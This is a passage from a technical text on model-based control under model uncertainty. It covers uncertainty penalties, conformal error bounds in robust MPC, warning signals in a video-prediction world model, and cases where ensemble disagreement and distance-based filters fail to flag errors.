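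This is consistent with the guarantee in *MOPO* that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that visits only states with small estimated error. On such data, every policy of that kind keeps the pole near the bottom.

Averaging without a penalty leads to more exploration. If one of five networks predicts that the swing-up works and the others predict no reward, the plan averages 12 points, compared with 0 for hanging still. The planner tries it, and even a failed attempt supplies data from higher up. So a penalty makes most sense when failures have serious consequences or the dataset is fixed, and much less when failed swings are acceptable.

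Yu and colleagues measured the same trade-off on a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. A safety filter overrode the controller when its commands risked leading to unfamiliar transitions. They set the filter's threshold so that it would accept at least a chosen share of familiar transitions, and ran 1,000 trials at each setting:

| Share of familiar transitions accepted | Failed | Unfinished | Completed |
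|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.6% | 15.7% | 79.7% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 90.8% |

Tightening the filter from 95% to 90% nearly halved the failures and barely changed how often the arm finished. Tightening it further to 80% did not change the failure rate but tripled the number of unfinished runs.

### Error bounds inside a robust controller

A penalty discourages risky plans but doesn't show how wrong the model might be. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) instead calculate a bound on the model's error and plan so that the system stays safe for any error within that bound.

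The bound comes from conformal prediction. In its simplest form, an engineer measures the model's error on, say, 99 examples kept out of training and takes the 90th smallest. The error on a new example from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than that value, whatever the model or the distribution of the errors.

When a plan leaves the data, its states and actions no longer come from the same source as the calibration examples, as the method requires. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore weight each calibration example by ρᵈ, where d is its distance from the planned state and action and ρ is at most 1, so nearby examples count more. They then put an ellipsoid around each predicted state. A second network predicts how the size and direction of the error vary between states, and the weighted calibration errors set the ellipsoid's overall scale.

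The MPC planner then optimises a trajectory together with a feedback rule for correcting deviations from it. It computes a tube around the trajectory containing every path that errors within the ellipsoids could produce, and the whole tube has to avoid the obstacles. The cost function also favours trajectories close to the calibration data, and the controller adds each new measurement to the calibration set.

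The guarantee is that the real system meets its constraints over the 15-step horizon with a probability of at least 90% minus an allowance for the shift away from the data. It assumes that the distribution of errors changes at a bounded rate with distance, and that the calibration errors are independent of the error at the planned point. Nobody can check the first assumption where there are no data. The researchers acknowledge that adding measurements during the run can violate the second. Their implementation leaves out a term for the model's linearisation error, which they found to be small.

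The error bound can become infinite for plans far from the data. To reach 90% coverage over 15 steps, the method allows a miss rate of 0.67% per step. It gives the unknown error at the planned point a weight of 1 and treats it as infinite, so the bound is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 149. With 2,250 examples, their average weight has to be at least 0.066. A value of ρ close to 1 achieves this even for distant plans, but then the bound at the top of a swing is based on errors measured at the bottom, and the allowance can grow until the method guarantees nothing.

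Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method in simulation. A car with four state variables had to cross a gap between two regions of training data, and inside the gap the dynamics changed and steered the car towards an obstacle. In ten runs, ordinary MPC failed twice, a version with a bound of the same size in every direction failed once, and the full method never failed. With a quadcopter (12 state variables), the full method succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and ordinary MPC in 4. One of the full method's two failures was numerical and caused no collision. If the two methods were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six.

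In another test, the car started and finished outside the training data. The model's true errors at first fell outside the predicted ellipsoids, and they came back inside only as the controller gathered measurements. The car still reached its goal reliably, but the bound was wrong when the car first entered unfamiliar states, which is when a pole controller would most need an accurate one. Each planning step took 127 milliseconds for the car and 222 for the quadcopter, compared with 53 and 63 for ordinary MPC.

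### Warning signals inside a single large model

Training five copies of a model with hundreds of millions of parameters is expensive. Hansen and Wang looked for signals that one video-prediction model already produces. They tested three:

- The model decodes its predicted compressed state into an image and compresses that image again. A large difference between the two compressed states suggests that the prediction is unlike anything the compressor learned to handle.
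- The model forms each prediction by removing noise in several steps. If its estimate keeps changing between the later steps, the current state and action give it little to go on.
- The model makes the same prediction several times from different random noise, and the spread of the results plays the role of ensemble disagreement.

They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because more motion raises all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so predictions tended to be worse when the signal was higher.

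They also tested how well each signal detected two kinds of failure: ignoring the action and predicting no better than a frozen image. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Ignored action | No better than a frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding and recompressing | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Changes between denoising steps | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Spread between random starts | 0.873 | 0.934 |
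| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training images | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Motion alone detected the second kind of failure almost as well as the three signals did. When little moves, a frozen image is already an accurate prediction, so dividing by motion probably also accounts for part of the 0.80 correlation. The signals have a clearer advantage over motion alone in detecting ignored actions.

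The sequences were recordings from the 200 training tasks, so the test does not cover plans that an optimiser has chosen. Such plans are a harder test, and distance from the training data failed on them in experiments by Tian and colleagues.

### When the warning fails

Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't measure errors they all share. Suppose an engineer fits five linear models to resampled versions of the 300-sample recording of small swings. Their estimates of the effect of one newton on the pole will typically differ by about 0.5%, so at the top all five predict that one newton produces an acceleration of almost exactly +1 rad/s², but the true value is −1. For an upright pole at rest, they predict accelerations of around −32 rad/s² with a spread of 0.3. The true value is zero, so the error is about a hundred times the spread.

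Neural networks that start from different random weights can make different predictions, but how much they differ depends on the architecture and training as well as the data. Djeumou and colleagues trained an ensemble of five probabilistic networks on five short, noisy recordings of a mass on a spring, and found no clear relation between the ensemble's variance and where the data lay.

Their own model makes the relation explicit by training its noise term to have a minimum at every recorded point, rise in all directions around it and level off at a maximum that the engineer sets. On the spring, the resulting uncertainty matched the availability of data. But because the term depends on straight-line distance, it can be high where the model's predictions are still accurate. A cart three metres down the track may be far from every recorded state, yet the cart's position does not affect how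 the pole moves. An engineer can leave the position out of the distance, but has to know beforehand that it doesn't matter.

Distance can also miss real errors. In Yu and colleagues' driving task, the model had learned to respond too weakly to steering near the obstacle, so its predictions for dangerous commands looked like ordinary driving. The average distance score stayed below the alarm threshold as they moved the steering further from the recorded commands. In some states the ensemble's disagreement even fell as the command became less familiar, because all the members had learned the same weak response.

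The consequences showed up in tests on a real robot, whose model was trained on an hour of collision-free driving. A random driver gave the commands, and a filter replaced those it judged unfamiliar. In 50 trials with the standard model, the ensemble filter replaced more than half of the commands, yet only 15% of the runs were safe. With a filter based on distance, 24% were safe, and with one based on a generative model of familiar transitions, 90% were. Retraining the model to respond more strongly to its commands raised these figures to 75%, 38% and 100%. The ensemble filter still replaced commands about as often as before, so its original problem was largely which commands it replaced.
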